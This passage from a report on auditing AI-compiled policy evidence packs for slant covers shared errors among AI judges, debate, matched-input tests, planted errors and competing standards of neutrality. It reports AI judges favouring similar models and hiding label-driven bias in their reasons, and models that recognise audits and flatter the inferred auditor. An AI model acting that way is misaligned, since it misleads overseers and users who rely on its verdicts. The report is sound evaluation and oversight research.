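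That doesn't easily explain the second result, that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Models from the same company also shared more errors, but the link between accuracy and shared errors remained after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where they knew them, architecture and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, using a measure that subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason for the trend.

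AI judges were also more lenient toward models similar to themselves. One Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own got higher marks than their accuracy justified. A checker that resembles the compiling system will probably miss some of its errors, because it will accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

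Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Hossain and colleagues' newer results mostly fit the trend. But on a second dataset, which covers safety, three Gemini models shared errors about as much as the small open-weight models did (0.32 against 0.29) and were no more accurate.

### Catching shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two checkers will both accept a false claim, which they call *false agreement*. If the checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

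false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance. The second is what the correlation adds.

The same formula gives the chance that two judges are both wrong on any kind of item. Two of the small open-weight judges, each wrong 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.20, would both be wrong on about 16% of items. Two of the frontier judges, each wrong 8% of the time with a correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong on about 5%. A client who upgrades to the frontier judges would therefore have fewer undetected errors in total, but the second judge would catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes. It would miss about 60% of them, compared with about 47% for a second open-weight judge.

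To use the formula, an auditor must know the right answers to some items, but Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require any. The auditor writes each claim together with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and puts them to each checker separately. An auditor of the wage subsidy pack could use "the average of these estimates is at least 4 points" and "the average of these estimates is below 4 points". If two checkers each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, which proves a shared error even if the auditor doesn't know the average.

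Suppose two checkers go through 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, and the check exposes these. In the other 4, at least one checker rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and look just like a correct verdict. The share of pairs in which both checkers contradict themselves is therefore a minimum for false agreement, and no one can establish a higher minimum from the verdicts alone.

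Gorbett and colleagues tried this on 15 open-weight models. They first adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes too often, which would otherwise have made the check look better than it is. For typical pairs of models on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. The minimum share that the check could prove false ranged from 2% to 11%.

The check is worth running because it takes only a second set of questions, but it is poorly suited to detecting slant. It catches checkers that accept too many claims regardless of side. A checker convinced that the subsidy fails will accept the claims against it and reject the claims for it without ever contradicting itself. Each claim also has to be paired with its exact opposite. "The subsidy works" and "the subsidy does harm" may both be false, which would break the guarantee.

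Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to mix model families. For this test, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. False agreement depends on the checkers' individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing specific pairs matters far more than choosing models from different families.

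Kohli's results are similar. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, at 0.60.

### Panels chosen for diversity

Company names may be a bad guide to diversity among models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, choose panels by how the models write. They collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then removed the part of the measured similarity that the texts' length and mix of characters would explain.

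Pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (an average partial correlation of −0.22), but it was negative on all ten and held after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning.

They then scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with equally capable panels. Under majority vote, the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers per 100 questions (11.4 compared with 12.7) and slightly more right answers (72.4 compared with 71.6). On the remaining questions, no three models agreed.

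This is a real reply to the pessimists, because the method needs no answer key and removes some wrong answers without reducing accuracy. However, it removes only about one in ten, which Tieman and Markou attribute partly to the limited diversity among current models. Under a stricter rule that required four of the five models to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions but were right no more often when they did answer.

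Mixing strong and weak models also adds variety. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel's worth rose from 1.88 to 3.83 votes and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier judges from different companies had reached 93.3% on the same items by themselves. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

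The gains could be larger if developers managed to build models that differed more. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation among the nine judges would raise their worth from 2.2 votes to 3.5 and close roughly half the gap to independence.

### From benchmarks to evidence packs

Nearly all of these studies count right and wrong answers on benchmarks, or choices between two responses. None measures slant in an evidence pack, so the results could overstate or understate how slanted a panel of checkers would be. Checkers can share many errors that fall evenly on both sides of a question, which would make a panel unreliable but not slanted, or they could share only a few errors that all fall on the same side.

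A bigger difficulty is that a slanted pack may contain no errors for the panel to find. If nine systems were asked whether it is defensible to count dropouts as out of work, all nine could correctly say yes. One way to get the panel to examine which side each choice favours is to instruct some of the systems to argue against the pack, as in the adversarial tests described next.

Checkers that read only the pack also share its gaps, so none of them would find the two paywalled studies. Choosing more diverse models won't change *b* here, because it comes from the sources. Each checker needs to do its own search, preferably with access to different sources.

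A panel still saves work when the auditor combines it with an anchor. In the consultation example, the auditor could take the majority label of nine systems to reduce noise, then correct it with the 400 human codes to remove the slant the systems share.

Disagreement among AI systems helps show where to look, as when the split among AI analysts over trading volume turned out to depend on whether they measured it in dollars or shares. It also helps identify less reliable verdicts. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was right on only 63.1% of those. Rechecking all 681 would cover about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, but the panel was meant to save that work. A more accurate panel would presumably disagree less.

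The other 29 wrong verdicts were unanimous, and a slant shared by all the systems is most likely to appear in verdicts like these. An auditor should therefore check some of the items on which the systems agreed. A random sample of 100 of the 319 unanimous verdicts would contain about nine mistakes, and if eight or nine of them favoured the same side, that would be good evidence of a shared slant.

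## The case for adversarial testing

The argument for adversarial testing is that the best way to find slant is to give the job to someone with a reason to look for it, much as courts rely on opposing lawyers. Someone who wanted the wage subsidy to survive, for example, would immediately ask which side each choice in the pack helps. An auditor can also give the compiling system cases designed to expose slant, or plant mistakes to see whether the audit catches them.

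### Two advocates and a judge

An auditor could set up a debate over the wage subsidy pack like this:

1. Choose a question with two opposing answers, such as whether the evidence supports stopping the subsidy.
2. Assign an AI system to each answer. Let both search for themselves and cite sources missing from the pack, quoting the passages they rely on.
3. Have both write at the same time and then reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds, so that neither always has the last word.
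4. Ask a judge for an opinion before and after reading the debate, and show a second judge the same debate with the speakers in reverse order.

Unlike a checker asked only whether the pack is accurate, the advocate for the subsidy would have good reason to mention the two paywalled studies, the treatment of dropouts and the upper end of the interval.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results of early experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. In 2023, debate worked better than advice from a single system when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In a 2024 project where the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat a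 judge answering alone. The 2023 result is encouraging for this use because a minister who hasn't read the underlying studies is in a similar position to the judges in that experiment.

More recent experiments have tested debate on questions where people already hold views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

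The average result for a single adviser combines two large, opposite effects. The detailed results imply that accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. An evidence pack acts as a single adviser too, so a persuasive slanted pack could do considerable harm. But if readers responded to packs in the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them better informed than a debate would. A client with a fairly reliable compiling system should therefore reserve debates for packs that look suspicious or are very important.

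Carro and colleagues tested debate on less familiar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single system made no significant difference. Since each question had two possible answers, 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

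AI judges benefited less reliably. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew many of the answers, which left little room for improvement.

### Judges who reward persuasion

Debate depends on the true side being easier to defend. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories whose culprit was known. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, and the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early anchor for the judge's opinion. Neither side could invent facts. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was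 right.

That is larger than the 6.9-point gain from debate in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, though the two tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a system to win debates would involve a similar selection, because it would reinforce whatever swayed the judges.

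*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a confident claim that a fault exists swayed AI judges far more than a request to check for one, especially when the claim seemed to come from an expert. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. The advocate attacking a pack may therefore have an unfair advantage, which would lead to false alarms.

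Reading an AI judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal its bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over answers with no known source, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons. In *Context Over Content* (2026), adding one sentence about the consequences of the verdict made judges more lenient towards identical content, and the judges did not acknowledge the effect in their reasoning.

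An auditor can avoid most of this by using a debate to find leads and checking them separately. Anyone can check whether the paywalled studies exist and recalculate the estimate with them included. The direction of the objections that survive checking is better evidence of slant than the number raised, which means little because an advocate told to attack will always find something. If specialists confirm ten objections and nine of them show that the pack was too hard on the subsidy, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, assuming the objections are independent and the advocates equally capable. Repeating the debate with the systems on opposite sides helps with the second assumption.

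Advocates can share blind spots, just as a panel of checkers can. Both experiments used the same model on both sides, so if that model counts dropouts as out of work by default, both copies may fail to challenge the choice. An auditor should use different models with access to different libraries. Better still, the auditor should invite objections from groups with a stake in the result, such as the finance ministry and an association of employers who use the subsidy.

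### Matched inputs

A *matched-input test* examines the system that produced a pack, whereas a debate examines only the one pack. The auditor gives the system two inputs that differ only in the direction of the evidence, the side favoured or the wording, then compares how it treats them. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer, so the method is attractive for contested questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used the idea on legal decisions, where people often dispute the correct outcome.

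The auditor could reverse the evidence on the wage subsidy by writing a second set of eight studies in which each effect is as far from the break-even line of 4 points as the original, but on the other side. An effect of 5 becomes 3, and the average of 4.6 becomes 3.4. Everything else, including the number of dropouts, stays the same.

Counting the dropouts as out of work lowers the figure for the original studies from 4.6 to 4.1 and the figure for the reversed studies from 3.4 to 3.1. The original studies go from 0.6 points above the line to about 0.1 above, while the reversed studies go from 0.6 below to about 0.9 below. The system applied the same rule both times, but it nearly eliminates the case for the subsidy and strengthens the case against it.

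The test also works on the summary. The pack's interval of 2.0 to 5.2 becomes 2.8 to 6.0 when reversed. For the original, the system wrote that the evidence does not establish that the subsidy covers its cost. For the reversed version, a system that treated both sides alike would write that the evidence does not establish that the subsidy *fails* to cover its cost. If it repeats the original sentence, that sentence is still true, but the repetition shows that the system puts the burden of proof on the subsidy whichever way the evidence leans.

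### Separating slant from inconsistency

AI systems often respond differently to the same request, so some paired responses will differ by chance. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in otherwise equivalent international conflicts. To account for chance differences, it also rewords the opening sentence without changing the countries and uses the resulting inconsistency as a baseline. Swapping countries raised the test's bias index 1.24 points above that baseline for the main questions, compared with 0.57 points for control questions.

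An auditor who measures only the size of the differences needs this baseline, because even chance differences have an average size above zero. If the auditor also records which side each difference favours, chance differences should cancel out over many pairs and leave any slant visible.

The wording of the question matters too, especially when an AI judge compares the responses. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges on the same question in positive and negative form, for example whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. Giving the same answer to both was a contradiction. GPT-5-mini had the lowest contradiction rate, 5.7% averaged over four tasks, followed by GPT-5 at 5.8%. The 66% mentioned earlier came from a very small Llama model.

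Some judges also tended to say yes whatever the question, while OpenAI's models tended to say no. A judge that tends to say no will too often miss slant when asked whether a pack is slanted, and too often report slant that isn't there when asked whether the pack is fair. Auditors can detect this by asking both questions about every pack and looking for contradictory answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends comparing the rate of these contradictions with how often the judge disagrees with itself when the wording stays the same, since only the excess comes from the wording.

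Scoring individual sentences can show where in a summary the unequal treatment occurs. *JANUS* (2026) describes an AI judge that compares each sentence with the fact behind it. A sentence scores 1 if its wording makes an institution's goal look better than a neutral statement of the fact would, −1 if it makes the goal look worse, and 0 otherwise. A sentence that softens bad news about the goal therefore scores 1. Omitted facts have no sentence to score, so the auditor would have to count them separately.

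### The laboratories' even-handedness scores

Two of the largest AI developers published matched tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides. *Clash of Languages* (2026) explains that its rubric covers even-handedness between the two responses, refusals, and hedging, which includes caveats and opposing arguments. The test can therefore detect when a model adds many more caveats to one side's case. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reported the company's result for its newest model at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

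OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model looks for five faults, including asymmetric coverage, which means emphasizing one legitimate view and neglecting others. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

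The five versions are not closely matched. On family values, for example, the neutral version asks whether young mothers are happy, while a conservative one asks why the media opposes women having children young. Such different questions may deserve different answers, so some of the measured bias could come from the wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, was also the grader and may have been lenient towards its own habits.

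OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most of those conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is a poor guide to bias in a system that mainly writes policy briefings. The test excluded web search and the choice of sources, so it did not cover the stage where a system gathers evidence. To test that stage, an auditor could give the system a closed library of documents, reverse their conclusions, and compare which documents it cites before and after the change.

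Other results suggest caution about relying on a single high score. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, found no reliable difference in quality between political sides across 556 sets of matched English prompts. But *Clash of Languages* found that neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, so a ministry that works in another language would have to repeat the test in that language. People may also disagree with the graders. In a large survey, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models leaned liberal, judged by approval from people on each side. Approval is a different standard from equal treatment, and which one an auditor should use is part of the dispute over neutrality.

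### Systems that recognize the test

A matched-input test is useful only if the system behaves the same way in normal work. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models to describe who was probably asking them questions from political surveys. The models described a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, often citing the multiple-choice format as a clue. 75% of the time, they predicted that this person wanted the answer favoured by Democrats.

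When the asker gave no identity, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 questions that divide Americans by party. The share changed little when the asker claimed to be an academic auditor, but fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that such audits partly measure how models adapt to an auditor. An official who mentions the minister's views in a prompt might get quite different work from the same system.

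This adaptation creates a more serious problem for paired prompts. If each prompt reveals what its writer wants, a system that gives both writers what they want may look even-handed. In AlgorithmWatch's test with two politicians' offices, the chatbot treated the offices equally in that it offered each one evidence for its own position, but both summaries were slanted.

An auditor can separate the two effects by varying the evidence and the client's wishes independently. For the wage subsidy, the auditor would make four requests, supplying favourable and unfavourable studies, each for a minister who hopes to keep the subsidy and for one who hopes to stop it. The conclusion should change with the studies but not with the minister. The requests should come through the client's usual account and look like its ordinary work. This makes the test harder to recognize, though a system built to avoid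 detection might still recognize it.

### Planted errors

Even a thorough audit leaves the question of how much it missed. To estimate this, someone other than the auditor inserts known mistakes into the pack and records how many the auditor finds. Suppose the auditor finds 30 of 40 *planted errors* and 12 real ones. The detection rate is 30/40, or 75%, so the estimated number of real errors is

12 / 0.75 = 16

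and the auditor has probably missed about 4. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which puts the number missed between about 2 and 8. There is further uncertainty because the auditor found only 12 real errors.

This method can also correct for a slant in the audit. Suppose an auditor who dislikes the subsidy finds 18 of the 20 planted errors that make it look better, but only 12 of the 20 that make it look worse. If the auditor also finds six real errors of each kind, the pack looks balanced. But the estimated totals are 6/0.9, or about 7, that make the subsidy look better and 6/0.6, or 10, that make it look worse, which suggests that the pack is slanted against the subsidy.

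AI auditors now find a good share of planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors across ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model again did not find more. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right, so a human auditor using it could have a lot of extra reading.

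*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker for both missed mistakes and false alarms. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. If real mistakes were as easy to find as the planted ones, those papers would contain about 438, and the checker would have missed about 175.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, show how much detection depends on the kind of error. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which looks up the cited papers. On the astrophysics papers, the two reviewers with the highest overall scores found these shares:

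| Planted error | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| General issues, such as contradictions | 82.2% | 72.7% |
| Misrepresented citations | 46.7% | 18.2% |

Misrepresented citations are the closest of these to slant. The worst reversed the cited paper's conclusion, much as Deloitte's Australian report cited an article in support of the opposite of the article's position. Looking up the sources helped a great deal with these errors, but made no clear difference on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

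An auditor should therefore estimate missed errors separately for each type. Suppose the 12 real errors the auditor found are 10 wrong numbers, a type the auditor catches 80% of the time, and 2 misrepresented citations, a type the auditor catches 18% of the time. The estimated total is 10/0.8 + 2/0.18, or about 24, so the auditor has missed about 12 errors rather than 4, and most of them are misrepresented citations.

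Neither benchmark tested human reviewers on its errors. In the 2024 trial described earlier, teams without AI did best at finding major errors, but the models have improved greatly since then.

### Real errors can be harder to find

Planted errors give a misleading estimate if real ones are harder to detect. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *SCIENTIST CREW*, planted wrong citations and exaggerated claims in papers, and their AI auditor flagged every one. The formula would therefore give an estimate of zero missed errors of these kinds. But when two people read five finished papers, they found five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. The auditor caught three of them under its original rules, and four after the developers made the system list what each study had not tested.

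Omissions are harder to detect. All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission. Litvak suggests estimating the total number of real errors of each type by dividing the number found by the detection rate for that type, but points out that this fails when no system can find a type at all. The detection rate is then zero, so the estimate could be any number.

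A study that the compiling system never included leaves no gap in the pack, unlike a deletion from a finished paper, which may leave one that a careful reader could notice. To test whether an audit would detect such an omission, the client can deliberately remove an eligible study from the text, the tables and the list of sources, then recalculate every figure.

The client can plant a whole slant in the same way. Specialists take 40 packs that they consider balanced and rework 20 of them, always choosing the defensible option that hurts the programme. The auditor receives all 40 without knowing which were reworked. If the auditor flags 14 of the reworked packs and 1 of the others, the audit has a power of about 70% and a false positive rate of about 5%, although with only 20 unaltered packs the actual false positive rate could be as high as 25%. This directly measures the audit's ability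 to find slant, which a count of false statements cannot do. The test still relies on the specialists to decide which packs were balanced.

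## The dispute over what counts as neutral

The specialists who choose balanced packs for that test need a definition of balance, as does an auditor who decides which specifications are defensible or which of two options favours a programme. Four definitions are in use, and they often conflict. An evidence summary may count as neutral if it is faithful to the sources supplied, gives each side equal space, weights studies by their strength, or is supported by later outcomes.

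### Ten studies, four summaries

Suppose a region is considering a scheme to mentor teenagers so that they miss less school, and ten studies of such schemes exist. Seven are small and measure absence before and after mentoring, without a comparison group. On average, they found that absence fell by 3 days a year. This is weak evidence, because schools tend to refer pupils after an unusually bad year, so attendance would probably have improved anyway. The other three are large randomized trials, and their average effect is zero.

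| Standard | A summary that meets it | Objection under another standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the sources | "Seven of ten studies found that mentoring reduces absence." | Strength of evidence: favours mentoring, because it counts weak and strong studies equally |
| Equal space | "Some studies find that mentoring reduces absence, while others find no effect." | Fidelity: disfavours mentoring, because it presents seven against three as a draw |
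| Strength of evidence | "The best evidence suggests that mentoring has little or no effect on absence." | Equal space: disfavours mentoring, because it leaves out the case for it |
| Later outcomes | "There is a 4% chance that mentoring cuts absence by at least half a day a year." | Fidelity: disfavours mentoring, because no source gives this figure and seven found a much larger effect |

An auditor who counts studies will find the second summary slanted against mentoring, while one who weighs them by quality will find it slanted in favor, because it treats seven weak studies as equal to three good trials.

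### Fidelity to the sources

Fidelity is the easiest standard to audit because the auditor compares each statement with its source and needs no opinion about mentoring. The client remains responsible for choosing the sources.

A faithful summary of one-sided sources is also one-sided. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added factually grounded documents from one side to the material that AI systems searched on 210 controversial questions. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models tested shifted towards that side. They point out that such answers can still score well on the usual measures of faithfulness.

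Faithful summaries can also pass on the faults of weak studies. For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025) gave models the studies behind 100 medical reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the experts'. Unlike the experts, every model lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. Newer models may do better, but a client who asks only for a faithful summary has not asked them to question the studies.

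### Equal space for each side

Supporters of equal space argue that people can reasonably disagree and that a compiling system has no authority to settle the matter for them. Equal space also suits questions of value, such as whether schools should spend money on attendance or on teaching.

Yang and colleagues turned this standard into a filter that passes two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one to the model. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and treated an average of zero as the target. Together, the filter and a prompt against bias moved the average about 0.11 to 0.35 closer to zero.

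The filter was designed for questions with no generally accepted answer, and it would be a poor choice for the mentoring studies. If it classed the three trials as opposing mentoring, it would keep two of the seven weak studies and two of the three trials. The share of studies against mentoring would rise from 30% to 50% for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Journalists call the misuse of this standard *false balance*. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) attributes it to taking a principle that is fair for opinions and applying it to facts, where the truth need not lie in the middle. Whether mentoring reduces absence is a question of fact, even if the evidence is uncertain.

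### Weight by strength of evidence

Medical reviewers, who have the most experience with weighing evidence, argue that a badly designed study can be wrong in a predictable direction, so counting it equally with a good one passes on its bias. Cochrane's reviewers judge each study's risk of several kinds of bias. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) explains that two people do this independently, record their reasons and settle disagreements through discussion. Many reviews then use the GRADE system to rate the whole body of evidence from high to very low certainty. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as imprecise results.

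This still leaves room for choice. Suppose each of the seven weak mentoring studies has a standard error of 1.5 days and each of the three trials has one of 0.5. An analyst who weights all ten by precision alone would estimate that mentoring reduces absence by 0.6 days (95% interval 0.1 to 1.1). An analyst who uses only the trials would estimate a reduction of zero (−0.6 to 0.6). Both could say that they gave more weight to stronger evidence, but only the first would report a statistically significant benefit. I would trust the trials here, because weighting by precision does not correct for the weak studies' lack of comparison groups.

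Nesta, a British innovation foundation, automated the weighting of evidence in Policy Atlas, its AI tool for policymakers. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that a model first gave each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell how the tool had reached them. In the current version, a model sorts documents into categories using their titles and abstracts. Systematic reviews get the highest base score and expert opinion the lowest, and fixed rules then adjust the scores, for example by penalizing small samples in causal studies.

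The model chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 documents that people had labelled. Nesta also acknowledges that its hierarchy reflects "a particular evidence-based worldview". For instance, a small qualitative study may be what an official needs to understand how people experience social care. The tool therefore keeps lower-ranked documents and shows the reason for each rating so that users can disagree.

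Readers can also mistake an evidence-strength score for a recommendation. Policy Atlas rates a group of similar interventions by the highest qualifying score in the group, but caps the rating for problems such as reliance on a single study. The three trials would therefore raise the rating for mentoring, even though they found that it doesn't work.

The Stockholm Environment Institute's scoring system would have roughly the opposite effect. It scores 2,164 evaluations and audits for signs of policy success, giving 90 points to a finding that a policy was effective and 10 or fewer to a finding that it was not (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026, *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*). Dzebo and Kappe say that they designed the system to identify well-evidenced success, and that a low score could mean a failed policy, incomplete reporting or both. A convincing evaluation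 that found no benefit could therefore score as low as an uninformative one. A client who uses either score should ask for the direction of the findings separately.

### Accuracy against later outcomes

The attraction of outcomes is that nobody has to agree on the weights beforehand. The compiling system states a probability, and the auditor waits to see what happens. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the real chance is *q* and the system states *p*, its expected score is

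*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Lower scores are better, and stating the real chance gives the lowest expected score. Reporting a 20% chance as 50% adds 0.09 to the expected score. But the inflated forecast still scores better than the honest one whenever the event happens, which is one time in five, so the auditor needs many forecasts to detect the slant.

This standard gives little guidance on what to write before the outcomes are known. The 4% in the table is based only on the three trials and treats their estimate as a normal distribution for the true effect. The precision-weighted estimate from all ten studies would give 68%.

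Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this kind of forecasting on biological hypotheses. Models read the results of related experiments and estimated the chance that a withheld result supported the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time, largely because their probabilities were too low.

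By this standard, the models gave the hypotheses probabilities that were too low. But Igoe and colleagues had balanced the questions so that half the hypotheses were supported. In a field where most hypotheses fail, the same low probabilities might be about right. The result of even a test against outcomes therefore depends on which questions the auditor includes.

If the region rejects mentoring because of a pack, nobody will learn whether the scheme would have worked there. Errors from an overly pessimistic system may therefore be harder to detect than those from an optimistic one, whose favoured schemes go ahead and can be seen to fail. The region could avoid this problem by occasionally piloting schemes that the packs advise against.

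### The sceptical view

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no neutral point exists from which to measure political slant. A moderate position is still a position, and declining to take one tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also difficult to judge by consequences, which are uncertain, or by intentions, which nobody can fully know.

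On this view, the claim "the pack is slanted" is incomplete, like "the town is 40 kilometres away", because it lacks a reference point. The auditor has to add one, for example "slanted towards mentoring, compared with a summary that weights studies by strength". Fisher and colleagues still think developers should approximate neutrality, and they set out eight ways of doing so, including presenting all reasonable views and labelling biased output.

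The argument is strongest on questions of value. No study can show how many days of attendance would justify the cost of a mentor, or whether a scheme should have to prove that it works before receiving money. The argument is weaker on questions of fact, because mentoring either reduces absence or doesn't, whatever anyone considers neutral. Most evidence packs contain both kinds of question, and an auditor who separates them will have less to argue about.

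### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has made neutrality a condition for the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The *truth-seeking* principle requires a model to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The *ideological neutrality* principle bars it from manipulating responses in favour of ideological dogmas.

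The first principle seems closest to weighting by strength of evidence. The second doesn't match any of the four standards. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), it bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A slant that a model picked up by accident in training would not break this rule, nor would one that a minister's office asked for.

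The same memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documents such as model cards and give users a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Agencies were applying the principles differently by October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates and called compliance mandatory. By contrast, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts"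 to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow.

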